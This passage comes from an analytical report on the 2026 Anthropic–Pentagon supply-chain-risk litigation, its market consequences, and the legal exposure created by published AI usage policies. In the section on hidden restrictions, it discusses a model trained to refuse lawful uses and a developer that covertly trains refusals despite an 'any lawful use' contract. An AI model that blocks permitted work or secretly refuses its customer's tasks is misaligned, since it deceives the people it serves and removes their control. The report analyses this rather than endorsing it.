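There is also no record of a company refusing the same uses quietly. The nearest comparison is Anthropic itself in autumn 2025, when it was resisting the "all lawful purposes" term in private and nobody had threatened it. But those talks were still open and had no deadline. By late February, Anthropic's refusal was both firm and public, so timing alone cannot show whether the firmness or the publicity provoked the government. OpenAI publicised its own red lines, accepted the term and kept its contract, so publishing limits was apparently not enough on its own to bring a penalty.

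The publicity that Lin described consisted of an essay, an interview, a public refusal and press coverage of a negotiation. She does not suggest that officials minded Anthropic listing its restrictions on a web page. If she is right, the government punished Anthropic for arguing with it in public, and a developer could publish its rules and still decline to comment when an agency objects to them.

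Lin's reasoning also treats a lost sale and a penalty as legally different. Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as a buyer, for example by ending a contract. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because the government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private firms not to deal with it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government.

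### The D.C. Circuit's finding that refusal was the cause

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

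On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic in case No. 26-1049. It was reviewing a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

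Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could refuse to install a new version, but its AI would then fall further behind, and the majority said the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for its support for regulating AI. Lin was concerned with slightly different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms, which an official might resent even if he had no view on AI regulation.

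Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

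The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny quotes the dissent as saying the opposite, so the Clearinghouse probably left out the word "not".

### Why both rulings can stand

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and each court reviewed the designation under one of them.

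| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
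| Cause of the government's action | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Set aside | Upheld |

The rulings are fairly easy to reconcile legally. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and a company that openly states its terms does not much resemble one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny. The court held only that those conclusions did not control under the broader 2018 law. Anthropic therefore won one case but lost the other, which kept it excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

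The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Different parts of the government's response may have had different causes. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's refusal of one contract term cannot easily explain measures that broad, so anger at the publicity is a more likely cause. The refusal alone more easily explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. But Hegseth made the formal designation under both laws at the same time, and both courts considered Michael's reasons for it but interpreted much the same evidence differently.

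The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Michael had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found that this fear rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if asked. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had put its case to the Pentagon afterwards and lost. Under that ruling, a developer cannot count on a chance to explain itself before it loses the Pentagon's business.

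### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The case for the government is that a supplier should not be able to rule out lawful military uses of its product, because elected leaders and their appointees answer for military operations, not software companies. This argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

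Michael said that at a meeting during the negotiations, on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility, but a commander could well see having to phone a supplier for permission during an operation as a veto, even if the supplier always agreed.

However, a contractual ban gives a supplier much less power than a veto would. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model already in use. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, the company could have complained or sued, but it could not have stopped the operation. A model trained to refuse can block a use directly, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

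The simplest reply to the veto argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. A supplier that the customer can replace can veto the use of its own product, but not the customer's operations. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used security law.

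This reply is weaker for other contractors' software. Many defence firms had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, so Anthropic's terms could still have affected military work after the direct contract ended. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of military systems, but it does not justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, or telling every civilian agency to drop it.

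The government also undermined its own argument that Anthropic was dangerous. Days before calling the company a threat to national security, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought neither action was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. Both would make sense if the government wanted the product without the restrictions.

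### What the rulings mean for a company that keeps quiet

In the previous section's cost comparison, the company's cheapest choice depends on which court is right. Suppose a designation adds 8 units to the starting values used there. If the government punishes publicity, the 8 is added to *P*, the extra cost of a restriction being public. Publishing the limit then costs 21, dropping it costs 12 and keeping it confidential costs 10.4, so the company keeps it confidential. If the government punishes the refusal, the 8 is added to *R*, the cost of having the restriction at all. Publishing still costs 21, but confidentiality now costs 16.8, so the company drops the limit for 12.

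A company that publishes its restrictions loses the same amount whether the government is punishing the restrictions or their publication. Other developers who watched what happened to Anthropic therefore learned that its approach led to large losses, but not whether it would have lost less by refusing more quietly.

Lin found that the publicity brought on the penalty, which seems to give companies a reason to keep quiet about their restrictions. But she also held that the government may not impose such a penalty, and companies risk less by speaking if courts reliably undo punishments for speech. Lin protected Anthropic fairly quickly, 27 days after the orders, though the company had to sue and did not get a final ruling until six months after them.

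Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company gains very little by not publishing its restrictions, because the Pentagon knows about a refusal anyway. The majority's definition of manipulation could also apply to any developer that trains new versions of its models to refuse certain requests, as most developers do, so a developer that wants to be safe from this law has to satisfy the Pentagon.

#### The danger of a hidden restriction

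The government also feared restrictions it could not see. Michael's memo warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". In court, the government argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a future model's behaviour to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments, but it offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

Lin found little to support this. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals judges were more sympathetic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and that Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Buyers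 who cannot fully inspect a product have to rely partly on what its maker tells them.

A developer therefore needs to distinguish between keeping a limit out of the press and keeping it from the customer. It can ban surveillance in a confidential contract, and the Pentagon then knows what it is buying and can object only to the refusal. But a developer that signs an "any lawful use" term and trains the model to refuse surveillance work anyway is doing exactly what the government said it feared, and would have a weaker defence than Anthropic had. It could not rely on Henderson's dissent, because its enforcement would be neither honest nor upfront, and a hidden refusal is much closer to sabotage than a ban written into a contract.

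In the comparison of the company's options, *H* is the harm from being caught hiding a limit, and it starts at 4. If the government punishes publicity, confidentiality stops being the least harmful choice for the company once *H* passes 12, and the company does better to drop its limit. A military customer that finds an undisclosed restriction in a system it depends on could plausibly react badly enough to push *H* past 12.

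The majority's reading of the 2018 law weakens one incentive for honesty. If a developer's motives do not matter, a company that openly states its restrictions and one that hides them may both count as manipulating their products. Candour would exempt a company from the law under Henderson's reading, but it does not under the majority's. The open company still has a practical advantage, because customers can plan around restrictions they know about.

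### Evidence that the punishment deterred others

Lin thought that the government wanted other AI companies and defence contractors to notice what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told her that these companies had noticed. In a passage quoted in her order, the associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and companies having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Their members feared that they could face similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of AI.

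This is good evidence that contractors were afraid, though the associations were writing in support of Anthropic and had reason to stress the harm. It is weaker evidence that companies disclose less as a result. Much of the disruption the associations described came from having Claude inside a product, which makes a firm wary of its suppliers but does not affect what it publishes about its own restrictions. The employees' concern was more relevant because it was about open discussion, but they too described a threat, and neither group named a developer that had hidden or shortened its usage policy because of what happened to Anthropic.

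Companies will be more careful about criticising the government in public if they believe the account in Lin's ruling, and more careful about refusing the government's terms if they believe the D.C. Circuit's.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that US companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, which applies equally to companies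 that refuse in private.

The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and agreeing to rehear the case would not settle how the full court interprets the word "manipulate". The exclusion under the 2018 law stays in place until the full court rules otherwise.

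## What a public refusal cost and earned in the market

In March 2026, Anthropic told the court in California that the government's orders could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company earned more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. This growth doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because the court blocked most of the orders within a month and nobody knows what the company would have earned without the dispute.

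### The losses Anthropic reported

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, three of its executives gave the court written statements. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the main figures from those statements.

The losses already incurred were fairly small. A financial technology customer cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million, saying the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more money to Claude. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the president's order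 probably caused this loss, not the Pentagon's designation.

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. These inquiries count as lost business only if the customers then left or bought less.

The largest figures were forecasts. In a declaration reprinted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, explained that his team based them on how customers might interpret the orders. Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers thought the orders banned Claude only in work for the Pentagon, and much more if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would lose them government contracts. Rao thought defence contractors were the most likely to take this broad view. He estimated that revenue from them, and from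 other firms that depend on the Pentagon, could fall by 50–100%. Across all customers, after allowing for how likely each was to take the broad view, he estimated a loss of "multiple billions of dollars".

| What the executives reported | Amount | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract cut by half | $5 million | Lost |
| Paused contract | $15 million | Might resume |
| FDA project | Over $100 million | Partner had switched, but the revenue was only expected |
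| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Forecast |
| All expected public sector business | Over $500 million a year | Forecast, if defence contractors cut ties |
| All customers | Several billion dollars of 2026 revenue | Forecast, depending on how customers read the orders |

The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the danger, because to get the injunction it requested, it had to show that it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair.

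The largest forecast no longer applied after Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March, because customers had much less reason to fear that buying Claude would lose them government work. Before the injunction, defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The injunction did less to protect Anthropic's revenue from the Pentagon itself, because the second designation, under the 2018 supply chain law, stayed in force. The narrower forecast of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost revenue may therefore have largely come true.

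Outside observers were also pessimistic. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) in early March that businesses would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic, and called the company's position a "nightmare situation". Later that month, insiders predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting designation would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts in the coming years.

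### Revenue and valuation before and after February

Before it went public, Anthropic regularly announced its run-rate revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) collected the announcements on his blog. The February valuation in the table comes from Chatly's *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion in Series H Funding at $965 Billion Valuation*, and the November one from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

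| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | |
| February 2026, before the orders | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | | About $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by about 56% in the six weeks before 12 February. At that pace it would have reached about $24 billion by 6 April, but it had passed $30 billion. This comparison is rough, because a single month can be unusual and the figure for the end of 2025 is approximate. Still, the figures show no sign that the dispute slowed the company's overall growth.

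The company's prospectus later gave actual revenue for each period instead of run rates. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) compares that figure, for the first half of 2026, with $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. The amended prospectus added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

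Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company returned to an operating loss. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and said that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation five days before the quarter ended, so any effect would appear in later results.

Rao had also warned the court of a spiral in which nervous customers would drive away investors, and the lack of capital would drive away more customers. But investors did not withdraw. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion, though Fortune (2026) noted that large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of this. In November the company raised more than $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. The shares closed 17% above that price on their first day of trading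 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

These sums are not evidence that investors rewarded the refusal, because investors were also eager to own OpenAI, which took the Pentagon's business. OpenAI closed its own record funding round in March at a valuation of $852 billion.

#### Why the lost government business mattered so little

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a draft prospectus described in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The ban may have reduced this share, but even the half a billion dollars a year Anthropic had expected from the public sector was only about 4% of its run-rate revenue in February.

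Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was much more dangerous. Nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter. All three cloud companies also sell to the Pentagon, so if they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost its main sales channels. Microsoft instead filed a court brief supporting Anthropic on 10 March (Microsoft, 2026). It had a commercial reason to, since it sells access to Claude.

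Anthropic came through the dispute with a product in high demand, powerful business partners and a quick injunction. A smaller developer that depended on government work could suffer far more from the same orders, so its executives could take little reassurance from Anthropic's revenue.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

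Anthropic also wrote that its public positions and stated values "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It still expected to keep speaking about AI policy and backing political groups.

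A prospectus is better evidence that a risk exists than that it is large, because companies have a legal incentive to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. SpaceX included a similar warning about its relations with the government. However, Anthropic attributed part of the risk to its public positions, not just to the terms it refuses. In the earlier cost comparison, that part belongs in *P*, the extra cost of a restriction being public. Those positions also include its support for AI regulation, so *P* for a usage policy alone would be smaller.

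Investors who dislike Anthropic's usage restrictions have little power to remove them. The company's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The company's legal form also requires it to balance profit against its public purpose. An executive at an ordinary listed company might face more pressure to drop such restrictions.

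Enforcing the usage policy against ordinary customers may cost Anthropic more than losing the government's business. The company estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking the policy, which would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on first-half revenue alone. Anthropic gives up some of this income whenever it cuts off such a customer, whether or not the policy is public, so the loss is part of *R*, the cost of having the restriction at all.

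### The rush to Claude and the boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. Social media users urged people to drop ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). That ranking seems to refer to iPhones, since the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude led on iPhones from Saturday and across all phones on Monday 2 March.

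The measurement firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on 28 February than the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775%, also on 28 February.

ChatGPT's other figures changed much less. Its US downloads rose 14% on the Friday, then fell 13% and 5%, ending about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level by the end of the weekend, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. The effect of the fourfold rise in uninstalls depends on how many people normally remove the app, but Lee gives only percentages.

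Claude gained more, from a much lower base. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. In-app subscription revenue rose 28% and then 25%, which suggests that some newcomers were willing to pay. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

Claude had also risen in Apple's US app store rankings from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. The dispute was already in the news by then, but far less prominently than on 27 February, so the final rise to first place is better evidence of a buycott than the earlier rise of about a hundred places.

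The boycott affected OpenAI's behaviour even though ChatGPT kept most of its users. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He also announced the contract's new wording on domestic surveillance. OpenAI had published its own red lines along with the deal, so stating limits was not enough to win users' approval. Users seem to have found Anthropic's limits more convincing because it had lost business over them.

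### Whether the shift lasted

Claude kept growing after the news coverage died down. By the end of May it had 10.3% of the worldwide market for AI assistants, compared with 46.4% for ChatGPT and 27.7% for Google's Gemini, according to Sensor Tower figures in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). This Chinese news report puts Claude's monthly users at 245 million and ChatGPT's at more than 1.1 billion. These totals probably cover more than mobile apps, so they can't be compared directly with the 60-to-1 ratio in March.

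ChatGPT held more than half the market until January, but Google also gained from its loss of market share. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, emphasised that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute. The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing. It became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

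Spending shifted more than usage did. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (凤凰网, 2026) cites estimates from AppMagic, another measurement firm, that consumers spent $7.5 million in Claude's mobile app in January and $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's mobile revenue grew 28% over the same period, to $312.2 million. For every dollar spent in ChatGPT's app, people spent about 3 cents in Claude's in January and 31 cents in July.

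Market growth cannot explain most of Claude's growth. Total monthly revenue for the ten largest AI apps rose 68% between January and July. Excluding Claude, it rose about 38%, while Claude's revenue grew thirteenfold. Something particular to Claude must have attracted these customers, but it could just as easily have been a better product as the company's stance.

The app also contributes little to Anthropic's income. Its $97.2 million in July was less than 2% of the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. That excludes subscriptions sold on the web, but most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses, which a consumer buycott cannot explain. The buycott could still have offset the loss of government work. Claude's annualized mobile revenue was about $1.1 billion higher in July than in January, roughly twice the public sector revenue that Anthropic had expected for 2026, so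 the dispute would need to have caused only about half of that increase.

### Employees as an audience

Anthropic's staff gave it a reason not to drop the limits. During the ultimatum in February, Fortune (2026) observed that Amodei could lose trust within the AI industry if he gave in. According to the prospectus, many employees joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, and morale could suffer and people could leave if they came to feel that it was not living up to its values. In the cost comparison, these risks are part of *D*, the cost of dropping a restriction.

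In a court brief, 38 AI workers at other companies also publicly criticised the government, warning of a chill on open debate. Signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, so this is weak evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit. A much better test would be to compare job applications, accepted offers and resignations at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before and after 27 February.

A memo to employees also caused Anthropic trouble. On 27 February, Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for refusing to support President Trump. The news site The Information published the memo on 4 March, and Amodei apologised for its tone. Government lawyers later cited it in court, although the district court found no sign that officials had known about it when they designated the company. This was an accidental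 case of Farrell and Gibbons' problem of two audiences, since a message meant to reassure employees reached the officials Anthropic was still negotiating with.

### What the figures can and cannot prove

Anthropic is the only US developer the government has treated this way, so there is no similar company to compare it with. Measuring the effect of the refusal would require knowing how Anthropic would have done if it had refused quietly or signed.

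Several other things changed at the same time. Insiders told Axios in March that rivals might need months to match Claude's usefulness in warfare, and businesses may have had similar reasons to prefer it. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memory, which Lee suggests may have helped people switch. The president's attack then made a fairly obscure app famous. Such publicity helps a company but isn't evidence of trust, because some people probably downloaded Claude because they had just heard of it, without caring about its policy on surveillance.

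A study of an earlier buycott had better data. In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya Foods praised President Trump at the White House, and both a boycott and a buycott followed. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used household purchase records to measure Goya's sales before and after. Boycott posts dominated social media, but sales rose by 22%. The increase was concentrated in heavily Republican counties, and they found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers, Goya's core market. The whole gain disappeared within three weeks.

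If Claude's buycott had faded as quickly, it would have ended around 20 March, and something else would explain the gains in May and July. But there is reason to expect it to last longer, because someone who switches AI assistants may subscribe, get used to the new one and stay, whereas a household can buy one can of beans to make a point and then return to its usual brand. The dispute could then have a lasting effect by persuading people to try Claude, even if they soon forgot why they tried it.

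To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether people who joined in the week after 27 February stayed as long as those who joined in January, and whether Claude grew faster in places that voted against the president. The geographic comparison worked for Goya because political support was the main thing that distinguished its new buyers, and grocery data covered individual counties.

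*Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat et al., 2020) is an event study of 293 occasions on which 149 companies took a public side on a divisive political issue. It compares each company's share price around the announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. On average, investors reacted badly. They appeared to see a public stance as a risky use of company attention, and their reaction depended partly on how far the stance departed from the values of the company's customers, employees and other stakeholders.

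This result gives executives a reason for caution, but it may not apply well to Anthropic. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years, so its refusal probably surprised few of its employees or civilian customers. The refusal displeased one important customer, the government, which could do the company far more damage than an offended consumer could. Most companies in the study faced no comparable threat.

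Nobody can repeat the test on the events of February either, because Anthropic's shares did not trade until 19 November. The company's revenue more than tripled between its February and May valuations, so the change in valuation can't isolate the effect of those events. The first-day rise in November can't isolate it either, since it reflects how the banks priced the sale as well as what investors thought of the company. The D.C. Circuit's decision on a rehearing will be the first major event in the dispute for which Anthropic has a daily share price.

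## How a published limit becomes a legal liability

A company that publishes a limit and then breaks it can face legal action for deceiving people. Publishing no limit avoids this risk, so lawyers have a reason to advise silence or vague wording, even if no official or customer objects to the limit itself.

### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in US commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the ban. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, break deception into three elements:

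1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or follows some other practice.
2. This is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

Suppose a developer's website says that nobody may use its model to track people without their consent, but the developer has secretly allowed a police force to do so. The claim is false, and a reasonable reader would believe it. A customer who chose the model for its privacy rules might have bought another had they known the truth. This third element, materiality, is the hardest to prove because few people read policies, and Solove and Hartzog note that the FTC has trouble showing that an unread statement was material. The FTC would have an easier case if the developer had advertised the limit to win customers.

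Usage policies carry less of this risk than privacy policies do. A privacy policy describes what the company does with people's data, whereas a usage policy mostly lists what customers may not do. If a customer breaks the rules, the developer has not misled anyone unless it misdescribed its own conduct, for example by claiming to enforce a ban that it ignores. Anthropic says it "may" warn users or cut them off, so failing to do so would hardly contradict its policy.

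Leaving out an exception can also be deceptive if the omission makes a published statement misleading. Anthropic's page on exceptions for government customers therefore gives the company some legal protection as well as informing the public. A developer that says nothing about surveillance is legally safer than Anthropic, because it has made no statement that an omission could make misleading.

The direct penalties are fairly modest. The FTC has limited power to impose fines, and nearly all its privacy cases have ended in settlements, though these can require a company to accept outside assessments and file compliance reports for years. Private lawsuits have achieved even less. After the attacks of September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued the airlines for breaking their privacy policies. All the contract claims failed, mainly because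 the passengers could not show damages. If an agency used an AI model to track someone, against the developer's published rules, that person would probably also have difficulty showing damages.

Liability benefits honest companies too. In Grossman's model of the apple seller, buyers can trust a precise statement because the seller is forbidden to lie. Laws against deception help create that condition in real markets. A developer that is sure it will keep to its limit expects liability to cost it little, and its promise is more believable because breaking it could bring legal penalties.

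### Statements to investors

US securities law is similar. Under SEC Rule 10b-5, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement of an important fact or tells a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers half-truths.

The law is stricter about the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company can be liable for an important false statement in them even if it believed the statement was true. Anthropic took on this risk with its November share sale. Each 1% fall below the offering price would add roughly $800 million in possible damages, less any part the company could prove had other causes.

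Courts usually dismiss investors' claims about general expressions of optimism, which lawyers call puffery, so a company can say fairly safely that it is "committed to responsible AI". It takes a larger risk by saying that no government customer is allowed to use its model for domestic surveillance, because someone could prove that false.

Anthropic described a different drawback of openness in its prospectus. It told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements for it "compared to less transparent competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). This is unusually direct support for the view that disclosure invites punishment, since the company said this had already happened. But the passage gives no example, and it concerns Anthropic's disclosures in general, which include long reports on the dangers of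 its models.

### What happened to privacy policies

Privacy policies offer a long-run test, because US companies began publishing them voluntarily and the FTC then began to enforce them. According to figures cited by Solove and Hartzog, 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001. Companies wanted to reassure customers and to persuade Congress that it did not need to regulate them.

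The FTC settled its first internet privacy case, against the web-hosting company GeoCities, in 1998. The risk of enforcement evidently did not stop other companies from publishing privacy policies. The risk was small, since the FTC brought only about ten privacy complaints a year between 1997 and early 2014. Many companies also had no choice. In 1999 Congress required financial institutions to give customers a privacy policy, and California later required one from commercial websites that collected its residents' personal information.

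In its early cases, the FTC mostly held companies to their own promises. The drug maker Eli Lilly had promised to protect the personal information of people who used its Prozac website, then accidentally disclosed some of it in an email to 669 people. The FTC blamed poor training and a lack of checks. The case warns AI developers that a company can break a promise through carelessness as well as by choice.

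The FTC then went beyond written promises. It accused Google of deception for ignoring users' existing privacy settings, on the theory that offering the settings implied a promise to respect them. It also relied more on the ban on unfair practices, which applies even if a company has promised nothing. The ban covers substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC treated some retroactive changes to privacy policies as unfair, so a company could not always escape a promise by deleting it.

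Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 87 clearly alleged deception and 46 clearly alleged unfairness. Companies still faced more cases over their own statements, but saying nothing protected them less than it had in the 1990s. This weakens the legal argument for AI developers having no usage policy.

#### Longer and vaguer

*Understanding Website Privacy Policies* (Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian, 2023) measured how the wording of English-language privacy policies changed between 2009 and 2019. It used a collection of about a million policy snapshots from roughly 130,000 websites, assembled for *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2020).

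Belcheva and colleagues counted vague terms from an existing list. They also trained a language model on about 4,500 sentences that people had rated for vagueness, then used it to classify the sentences in each policy. Over the decade, policies grew longer, and the proportion of vague statements rose while the proportion of clear ones fell. Reassuring phrases such as "we value your privacy" became steadily more common.

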